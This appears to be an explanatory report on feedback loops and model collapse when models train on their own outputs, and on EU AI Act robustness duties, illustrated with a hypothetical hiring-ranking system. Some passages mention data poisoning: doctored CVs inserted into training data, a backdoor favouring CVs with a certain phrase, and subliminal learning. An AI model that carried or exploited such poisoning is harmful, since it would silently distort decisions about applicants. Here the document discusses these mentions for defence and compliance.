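| *Data Feedback Loops* | Simulation with real training runs | 90 rounds, without people |
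| Glickman and Sharot | Laboratory experiments | From people to a model and back to people |
| Wilson and colleagues | Online experiment with simulated AI | From recommendations to people |

None of these studies followed a deployed product through several rounds of retraining. Each step in the loop is well supported, and it would be surprising if the steps never combined in practice. But the studies don't show how strong the loop would be in a particular hiring system.

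The closest thing to field data comes from hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) analysed 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in business and data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from the application alone, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have got the job after an interview. The data on human screening are observations, but the effects of using an algorithm instead are estimates, because the company never used the paper's models.

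The team trained its models only on applicants who had been interviewed, and predicted whether the company would hire them. It rejected two common shortcuts. The first, which the applicant-ranking company uses, is to predict whom recruiters choose, but this assumes that recruiters choose well. The second is to count everyone without an interview as a failure, which would have labelled 95% of this company's applicants as failures without any evidence about them.

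### Remedies for the hiring system

**Exploration** means choosing some cases that the system would normally pass over, to learn about them. The simplest version picks these cases at random. Each quarter, the ranking company could ask employers to interview a small random sample of lower-ranked applicants, then train the system on the results.

Li and colleagues tested a more targeted version. Their exploring model gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were most uncertain, usually because the company had interviewed few people like them. They compared it with an ordinary model that picked the applicants with the best predicted chances. After each round, both models added the results to their training data, but only for applicants the company had actually interviewed.

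| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

On these estimates, the exploring model led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, but still did far better than the recruiters. Li and colleagues also found that it learned more effectively in simulations where applicant quality changed over time, which matters for a product that has to work for years.

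An extra interview is a fairly harmless experiment, although it uses staff time and, if places are limited, takes an interview away from someone else. Exploration is much harder to justify in other settings. A bank that lends at random to people it expects to default may leave some of them with ruinous debts. A hospital that withholds alerts from random patients could let some of them die, so it would need real doubt about whether the alerts help, and probably ethical approval. Random police patrols would be easy to arrange but would subject some residents to more police attention just to collect data.

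**Weighting by selection probability** uses the same idea as the policing correction. Suppose the employer interviews half of 100 high-ranked applicants and 5% of 100 low-ranked ones, and that 20 of the 50 and 2 of the 5 turn out to be suitable. The raw records contain ten times as many good applicants from the top group. If each interview counts for one divided by its probability, the estimates are

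$$20\times\frac{1}{0.5}=40\quad\text{and}\quad 2\times\frac{1}{0.05}=40$$

so the two groups are equally good. Weighting harms no applicant and needs no new interviews, but the estimate for the low-ranked group is very shaky. One more suitable person among those five would raise it from 40 to 60. If the employer never interviews anyone from that group, there is nothing to weight, and only exploration will help.

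The method also requires that the records contain everything that influenced the choice. Li and colleagues consider this plausible at their company, because recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond a standard online form. The assumption would be false for an employer whose recruiters phone applicants first or know some of them personally. As a check, the team compared recruiters, since the company assigned applicants to them at random and some were much more lenient than others. Applicants who got through a strict recruiter did no better than those who got through a lenient one, which suggests that the recruiters weren't picking up on strengths missing from the records. Large employers may already have the data to run the same check.

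**Excluding machine-influenced labels** means training only on judgements that people made without the system's help. The ranking company would have to log whether each recruiter saw the ranking before choosing, and leave out the choices of those who did. If nearly all recruiters use the ranking, little new data remains, and it may come from unusual employers, such as small firms that never switched the feature on.

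The company could instead hide the ranking for a random share of vacancies. This denies nobody an interview, but recruiters would have to work harder on those vacancies and might overlook people a good ranking would have highlighted. Their choices would still not be fully independent of the system. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people gave biased answers before they saw the AI's choice, because they had learned from earlier rounds. The labels least influenced by the system would come from recruiters who rarely or never use it, though those labels would still reflect the recruiters' existing biases.

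These remedies do little about applicants who tailor their CVs to the system. Applicants write their CVs before anyone decides whether a recruiter will see the ranking, so the CVs in the random sample will be just as tailored as the rest. To measure that effect, the company would need applications from before the system existed or from employers known not to use it.

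## What happens when generated content re-enters training?

A ranking system affects its training data by influencing recruiters' choices, but a generative model can produce the data itself. Chatbots write web pages, which developers collect to train later chatbots. Job applicants write CVs with chatbots, and the applicant-ranking company trains on those CVs. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, the models undergo what researchers call model collapse, gradually losing rare cases and then most of their variety.

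Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace model collapse mainly to sampling error, because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly. A model too simple to fit the data, or training that fails to find the best fit, can add further error.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose 1% of the CVs in a model's training data came from former soldiers, and the model writes 100 new CVs to train its successor. Even if each new CV has exactly a 1% chance of describing a former soldier, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them does. The successor's training data would then contain no such CVs, and it could not pass any on.

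A larger sample protects former soldiers but not rarer groups. A group expected to appear once in a sample has about a 37% chance of being absent, whether the sample contains a hundred items or a billion. If every generation draws a sample of the same size, only one kind of CV will eventually remain. Shumailov and colleagues show that each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so former soldiers have a 99% chance of disappearing.

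The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each model looks at $n$ numbers, estimates their mean and variance, and draws $n$ new numbers from the resulting curve for the next model. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does. After $t$ generations, the expected variance is

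$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. (The figure for former soldiers is the same only because both are $0.99^{100}$.) This affects the tails far more than the middle. If the mean stayed the same and the variance fell to 37%, the share of values more than three original standard deviations from the mean would fall from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

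Collapse occurs even when each generation uses an unbiased estimate of the variance, meaning one that is right on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero in this case. The errors multiply across generations, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. The average over many runs stays constant only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In the median run, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations.

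Large samples slow this down greatly. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01% in 100 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise concludes that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions with many samples. This is less reassuring for language, because any collection of text, however large, contains a vast number of facts and phrases that each appear only a few times.

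### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. The continuations formed a data set of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

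The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on real articles, where a lower figure means better prediction. The original model scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards. When later generations were trained without any original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text that was highly predictable, but also more strange errors that the first model would almost never have made.

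In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This is encouraging, but the second version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not fully explain the result.

The team generated text with beam search, which may have made the collapse worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones. *Data Feedback Loops* compared beam search with sampling, which draws words roughly in proportion to their probability. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a generated text, a sign of repetitive output, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling.

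### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

The harsher version of the experiment threw away the old data in every generation. On the web, however, old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared the effects of replacing old data and of keeping it alongside the new.

The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Each model then wrote a new data set as large as the first. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on the original kind of story rose with each generation, even with ordinary sampling. When the new stories were added to all the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. A model that generates molecular structures gave similar results. For a model that generates faces, keeping the earlier data slowed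 the deterioration but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses still disappeared.

The team also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With $d$ inputs, $T$ examples per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error after $g$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times g$$

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{g^2}\right)$$

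The sum in the second formula never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by about 1.63. Accumulation adds less error because generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training data at the time, so its noise moves the model $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The original data make up 1% of the total by generation 100, but they still keep the error bounded. If the developer discards them and generates an equally large synthetic data set instead, the error grows slowly but without limit.

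Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion, also starting from linear regression. They mix real and synthetic data and ask what happens as the total number of examples $n$ grows. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the error is approximately

$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data differ from reality. More data shrink the first term but not the second.

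With 100 inputs, $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal to 1, and a synthetic share of 1%, the first term is 0.01 at 10,000 examples and the second is 0.0001, so nobody would notice the contamination. At a million examples, the two terms are equal. At 100 million, the error is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone, and collecting more of the same mixture barely helps. In the team's analysis, giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve this unless the weight goes to zero.

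Dohmatob and colleagues put the harmful share at "as little as 1%", while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their work for a figure of 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, because in the formula any fixed share, however small, eventually limits progress, but only if $c^2$ is above zero.

The two results rest on different assumptions about whether synthetic data improve as real data grow. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis, the synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models learned from limited, noisy samples, and doubling the data roughly halves that error. Dohmatob and colleagues hold fixed both the share of synthetic data and how far those data differ from reality as the total grows. They also define collapse more broadly, counting a model as collapsed if extra data stop helping, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask only whether error grows without limit over the generations.

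The real web probably lies between these assumptions. Newer models write better text than older ones, but the older text stays online. The language experiments are also inconclusive. Dohmatob and colleagues found that synthetic stories slowed a small model's progress, and they expected that progress to plateau but didn't observe it. In both studies, larger language models wrote even the "real" stories, so neither experiment started with human writing.

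### Bias can grow while the text stays fluent

Keeping old data in the training set may prevent model collapse but still let bias grow. *Data Feedback Loops* illustrates this with photographs of women in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing to show which are which. A classifier that always gives the most likely answer will label every woman a nurse. One that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time will mislabel more photographs but preserve the original proportions in the data used to train the next model.

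The researchers then ran the loop on real photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the labelled people were women. Their first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure was 97%. When people supplied half the new labels, it was still 95%. Activities with mostly male labels shifted towards men in the same way. The loop kept all its data and received new human labels in every round, so it met the conditions under which Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no collapse.

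The paper gives an upper limit for this kind of amplification. If people supply $m$ new labels per round and the model supplies $k$, and each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most $\delta$, the total stays below

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With a $\delta$ of 20 percentage points and 80% machine labels, the limit is 100 points, so it offers no protection. Reducing $\delta$ would help more than adding a few human labels, and developers can sometimes do this by sampling answers instead of always taking the most likely one.

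Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied models trained on earlier models' outputs and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups can all decline over generations. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran an experiment closer to the hiring example. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, each beginning with the first 30 tokens of a real one, and trained on those for five rounds. The gender gap in the table measures how unequally the model recognised men's and women's professions. The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

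| Training | Gender gap | Knowledge test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 16.1 |
| One synthetic round | 15.8 | 42.0% | 13.6 |
| Five synthetic rounds | 19.4 | 32.1% | 10.6 |
| Five rounds, with example biographies in the prompt instead of openings | 13.5 | 24.6% | 11.3 |

After one round, the gap had widened but the knowledge score had hardly changed, which supports the team's claim that bias can appear before visible damage. By the fifth round, the knowledge score showed obvious damage, even though perplexity had improved. The team measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement shows only that the synthetic biographies were easier to predict.

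For the version in the last row, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to where it began, while accuracy at recognising professions dropped from 80% to 72%. A fairness measure can therefore improve because the model has become worse for everyone. These results come from one small model and one data set, and a large commercial model may behave differently.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

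Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. They estimated that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

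The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a lower share in English-language pages from the same archive. The marketing firm Graphite, which counted only new articles, found a higher share, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI-written text |
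|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles since early 2025 | About half |

Much of the spread comes from whether studies counted new pages or all pages. The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain, since both teams used the same detector and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Much of that gap probably exists because Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors and left out very short pages, while the Pew team reported the share that the detector flagged.

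The share of AI text in a training set could be quite different again, because developers filter what they collect. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the web's most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5% on the least connected ones, so a developer that favours well-known sites will collect less of it.

There is no well-documented public case of a deployed model collapsing because it was trained on generated web text. Leading models have kept improving as the share of generated text on the web has risen. That is good evidence against a rapid, general collapse, but it doesn't show that the contamination is harmless, because developers have also added computing power and improved their filters and training methods. Overall scores could also hide losses in rare subjects.

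The web's style, however, has clearly shifted. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes in pages published since ChatGPT's release had become about twice as frequent as in early 2023. Later models will learn from that style even if the facts remain sound.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers also train on generated text deliberately. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes synthetic data as an increasingly important part of post-training. A developer that generates its own data knows which model wrote each example, chooses the subjects, controls the amount and can discard bad answers. It may have none of this knowledge or control when generated text enters its training data by accident.

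The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training at a much larger scale than the collapse experiments. Mixing natural text with model-rephrased text did not degrade performance, but adding textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch often did, even alongside plenty of natural text. One plausible reason is that rephrasing keeps the content of a human-written source, whereas a textbook written from scratch contains only what the model has already learned. The study doesn't show what would happen over many rounds.

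The ranking company could have the same problem on a small scale. If it has only 20 CVs from welders and uses a model to generate 1,000 more, most of the new ones will probably be variations on those 20. The data set will look balanced, but the system will learn little about welders with unusual careers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that repeated training on purely synthetic data eventually makes models worse, and that relying on a few synthetic sources makes them more fragile. A tampered source can also pass on hidden traits, as in subliminal learning.

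### Which remedies work?

**Keeping human data** has the best support, because it costs little and worked in most of the experiments that tried it. The ranking company should keep its applications from before chatbots became common, but these will slowly go out of date. An archive from 2021, for example, has no CVs from people in jobs that first appeared in 2025. The company would also need new human-written material, and the photograph experiment showed that even a steady supply may not stop bias from growing.

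**Origin labels** are easy for a provider to apply to its own output, because it can record what its system wrote and exclude that text from later training. They are much harder to apply to content from the web. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about what their models have produced, but say it is unclear how generated content could be tracked at scale.

Detectors are a weak substitute for labels. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an open detector and a commercial one from the same company agreed on 96% of pages. Most pages were human-written, so the two would often have agreed by chance. They scored 0.61 on a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to estimate a trend but not to judge a particular applicant's CV. Detectors can also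 miss more AI text in some languages than in others. Visokay and colleagues found that one of their detectors caught only about 15% of AI text in a test covering languages other than English, so a filter built on it would remove AI text from the English data but miss most of it in other languages.

**Watermarks** are hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. *Data Feedback Loops* reports that Google researchers watermarked machine translations because they worried about training their translation system on its own output. Watermarks can help a company filter out its own text, but not text from models without a watermark, and heavy editing may remove the pattern.

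**Selecting generated content with an outside check** can add information that the generating model lacked. For instance, a program can run generated code against tests and keep only what passes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) predicts short-term gains from this approach and convergence in the long run. The result can only be as good as the check, and a check that rejects unusual but correct examples will remove the same rare cases that collapse does. For the ranking company, approval by a recruiter who has already seen the ranking would not count as an outside check.

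## What must a provider do under the AI Act?

Article 15 sets goals and leaves the provider to choose measures that suit its own system. It doesn't require specific measures such as keeping human-written data, using a robust aggregation rule or hiding a ranking from some recruiters. The provider must show that the measures it chose were good enough, and most of the evidence comes from carrying out other duties in the Act.

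### When the duties start

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other sensitive uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Some accounts give 16 June or 29 June, the days on which the European Parliament and the Council approved it.

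The regulation didn't change the text of Article 15 but narrowed its scope. Makers of machinery no longer have to follow it directly, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules. For medical devices and most other Annex I products, the Commission can limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, so a medical device maker can't yet know which parts of Article 15 it will have to meet.

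Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. One unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose the applicant-ranking company releases its product in November 2027 and retrains it every quarter. The regulation doesn't settle whether new weights count as a change of design. If they don't, the system could go on learning from data shaped by its own rankings for years without having to meet Article 15. Relying on this would be risky, because a retrained model can rank people very differently even if the code hasn't changed.

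A provider may also be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. The European Union added this rule to the AI Act in 2026 as Article 42(3). The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act and, according to the accompanying recital, was added only to make it more visible. The recital also says that the rule applies only to requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity, so a declaration about passwords and software updates would not cover data poisoning. The rule does not cover feedback loops, because they come under robustness rather than cybersecurity.

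### How demanding is the wording?

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The required level therefore rises as defences improve, and a provider that chose an appropriate level in 2027 could fall short by 2029 if it changes nothing. Article 9 allows some risk to remain, as long as it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider has to keep reassessing the level and balancing it against the Act's other requirements.

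Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty in paragraph 4 is stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over attackers. Their reading is probably right. Although "as possible" could be read as a concession, paragraph 5 makes a broader one by requiring solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The duty on feedback loops, to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible", is also strict, so a provider that spends its whole budget on defending against attackers would neglect the more strictly worded robustness duty.

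Paragraph 4 also calls for "technical and organisational measures", while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. In practice, the ranking company would almost certainly need them. For example, restricting which employees may edit the hiring records is an organisational measure, and it may prevent more poisoning than any filter.

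The phrase "unauthorised third parties" raises a similar problem. An employee of the ranking company who doctors the records isn't obviously a third party. An applicant is, but has permission to send in a CV. That case seems fairly easy, because "unauthorised" can refer to the tampering as well as the access, and the applicant has no permission to use the CV to corrupt the next version of the model. For the employee, the provider should look at the later sentence about data poisoning, which covers attacks on the training data without limiting who carries them out.

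That later sentence requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate", so a provider that doesn't use federated learning, for example, doesn't need to filter updates from participants. But Nolte and colleagues read the sentence as requiring a provider to consider each part of the system separately, including the training data, the pre-trained components and the inputs. A provider that leaves out a measure should therefore be able to explain why.

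The measures must address "AI specific vulnerabilities", which the Act doesn't define. Nolte and colleagues suggest asking whether the weakness would disappear if a system of hand-written rules replaced the model. Poisoned hiring records count as AI specific under this test, since hand-written rules aren't trained on them. A stolen administrator's password doesn't, because the thief could misuse either system. The test works less well for malware in a downloaded model file, which would disappear along with the model even though it is an ordinary security problem. Paragraph 5 starts with a general duty that covers all three, so the provider has to act in each case, and the classification only affects which measures are needed.

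According to the European Commission's page, these measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The Act doesn't define these five verbs. The table gives one plausible reading of them for the ranking company.

| Verb | What the ranking company might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can edit the hiring records, and check where the language model came from |
| Detect | Compare each quarter's data and rankings with earlier ones, and investigate sudden changes |
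| Respond to | Go back to the last sound version and warn employers |
| Resolve | Remove the tampered records, retrain, and rank the affected applicants again |
| Control for | Limit how far any one source, such as a single recruitment agency, can shift the rankings |

The last row is the least certain, because "control for" is an odd phrase in this context. But the list clearly requires more than keeping attackers out. A company that has deleted its earlier models and can't trace which records trained which version would find it very hard to respond to an attack or resolve it, however good its prevention was.

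Performance must also be consistent throughout the lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues point out that some variation is unavoidable, because random starting weights and different samples of data slightly change the result each time a model is trained. They suggest that the acceptable amount depends on the context. If a system is retrained quarterly, its performance presumably has to be consistent across versions. Otherwise the provider could reset the baseline every three months and never have to explain a slow decline.

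### Does the feedback-loop duty cover retraining?

The feedback-loop sentence in Article 15 applies only to systems that keep learning once they are in use. It is unclear whether that sentence covers the ranking company, which retrains every quarter.

The company could argue that its product doesn't learn after release. Its engineers build and test each new version before releasing it, so the model is fixed while employers use it. This fits with Nolte and colleagues' view that the sentence is about online learning. But the product that employers bought does change in response to how they use it. The harm is also the same whether the system learns from its own influence every minute or every three months, and it would be strange if a provider could escape the duty by updating less often. The case against the company seems stronger, but no court or guideline appears to have settled the point.

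The answer may matter less than it seems, because Article 10 also covers the same data. It sets quality criteria for the training, validation and test data of any high-risk system that uses a trained model, whether or not the system keeps learning. A recital in the 2026 regulation describes Article 10(2)(f) and (g) as an obligation to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful biases. Each quarterly data set is a training data set, so the ranking company would have to examine each one for bias, including bias that its own rankings caused.

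The new Article 4a(2) makes this link to feedback loops explicit. It lets deployers and some other companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 4a(1) gives providers of high-risk systems a similar permission for their work under Article 10. The conditions are strict. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The deletion requirement suits a single correction better than a feedback loop, which can bring the bias back after every retraining. The ranking company might therefore have to collect the same information from applicants repeatedly.

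Article 10 doesn't help much with a model whose weights stay fixed, since the provider isn't assembling new training data. It could still matter when the model is first trained. If employers chose past recruits with the help of an older ranking tool, a new model trained on those choices would be influenced by that tool.

The general accuracy requirement in Article 15(1) is more useful for what happens later, and the resilience duty in Article 15(4) may also apply. Article 15(4) covers inconsistencies in the system's environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems", and isn't limited to systems that learn. A system interacts with people when recruiters come to rely on its ranking, and with other systems when hospital models make each other less accurate, as in Vaid and colleagues' simulations.

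The Act doesn't define "possibly biased outputs" in the feedback-loop sentence either. The duty would cover the intensive-care model that underestimates risk because its own alerts saved patients if "biased" means systematically wrong, but not if it means discriminatory. "Systematically wrong" is the safer reading, particularly because the biases that matter under Article 10 include those likely to affect people's health.

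### The records that prove it

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. The ranking company would therefore assess its own system, and an authority might not look at its reasoning until something had gone wrong, when the company's records would be the main evidence.

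| Duty | What the ranking company could record |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | How each of the three risks could arise, what it did about them, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Where each hiring record came from, who could change it, and whether the recruiter had seen the ranking |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Which base model and data went into each version, and how that version performed in tests |
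| Logs (Article 12) | Which version produced each ranking, and any unusual pattern in the results |
| Instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15) | The accuracy it claims, how it measured that accuracy, and the conditions that could reduce it |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Who may approve a retrained version, and who can withdraw it |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | How rankings and hiring outcomes change while employers use the system |
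| Incident reporting (Article 73) | What happened in a serious incident, and when it told the authority |

These duties depend on one another. For example, a recruitment agency might slip doctored CVs into one quarter's training data. Through monitoring, the provider sees that the agency's applicants have suddenly risen in the rankings, and it uses the logs to identify the version responsible. It then checks the technical documentation to see which data trained that version, and uses the data records to trace that data back to the agency. If any of these records is missing, the provider may know that something is wrong but not which version to withdraw.

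The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the company has to write it before release. The timing is especially important for feedback loops. If the company doesn't log from the first day whether recruiters saw the ranking, it can't reconstruct this later and may never be able to separate the choices they made independently from those they made after seeing the ranking. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start for hiring systems.

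The company also needs employers to tell it how new recruits turned out. As deployers, employers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep logs, but those duties don't guarantee that they will share this information, so the sales contract should require it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but they must still provide the same level of protection.

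Under Article 43(4), the provider of a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new conformity assessment for a change it planned in advance and documented at the first assessment. The ranking company could document its retraining schedule, its data sources, and the range within which each version's results must stay. A version whose results fell outside that range would not be a planned change. A version trained on poisoned data presumably wouldn't be one either, since the company planned to learn from recruiters' real choices.

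If the company tries to avoid the feedback-loop duty by arguing that quarterly retraining isn't continued learning, it also weakens its case for using Article 43(4). It might then face a new assessment four times a year, which would probably cost more than complying with the duty.

### Building on another company's model

The ranking company is responsible for the whole system, including the language model it downloaded. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked on this problem with a bank's developers and compliance staff. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of required documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions for the provider of a hiring system. One question is whether the provider has identified events at a supplier that could cause errors. For instance, a supplier might update its model without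 warning and change every applicant's score. The suggested evidence includes version records, a fallback, and monitoring for unusual results.

Many of the questions are hard to answer without the supplier's help. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, has to prepare two sets of documents. The detailed set explains how the developer trained the model and why it made its main design choices, and it goes only to the authorities. Companies that build on the model get a shorter set with high-level information about the model and its data. These companies most need to know whether someone could have poisoned the training data, but they have no automatic right to the details. Punzi and colleagues find that the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models leaves most of this gap open.

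Article 25(4) is meant to close the gap by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule would require even a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on them. It is hard to see how this would work when the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model. A standard licence might count as the agreement, though most contain little information about how the developer protected its training data.

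An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants turns it into a high-risk system, so the employer becomes the provider and takes on all the duties above. Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's original provider must hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that doesn't check the terms before starting could therefore be left with full responsibility and no help from the original provider.

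The model's developer has security duties of its own only if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause significant harm across the EU market or society. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. For these models, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model (including with adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues compare these duties with those for high-risk systems.

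| Who | Duty concerning attacks | Duty concerning accidental faults and feedback loops |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity | As resilient as possible |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | An "adequate" level of cybersecurity | None stated |
| Developer of any other general-purpose model | None under these provisions | None under these provisions |

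The difference between "appropriate" and "adequate" may mean nothing, because several official translations, including the German and French, use one word for both. The empty cells matter more, because if the ranking company builds on a small open-weight model, the model's developer may have had no duty under these provisions to guard against poisoning. Even a developer covered by Article 55 might not look for a backdoor that would hurt the ranking company. The Code of Practice requires every such developer to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A hidden preference for CVs with a certain phrase could seriously harm applicants and still fall well outside all four.

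### Who enforces the rules?

National authorities will supervise most hiring systems, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises those built on a general-purpose model developed by the provider or another company in the same group. A large AI developer that sold a hiring tool built on its own model would therefore answer to the AI Office, while the ranking company would answer to a national authority for a very similar product.

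Member States set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, and the lower of the two applies to companies just above the size limit for small businesses. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores its orders.

In 2026 the European Union made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. A supplier that refuses to agree on the necessary information now risks being fined itself. This should help the ranking company in negotiations, although the company would probably still be reluctant to report a supplier it can't easily replace.

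### Is the wording too vague?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise Article 15 for setting general aims without metrics or thresholds. They argue that "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which disturbances. The same loss of accuracy could be trivial in one system and unacceptable in another. A filter that keeps harmful videos away from children should hardly ever let one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A system for spotting shoplifters may reasonably raise some false alarms to avoid missing thieves.

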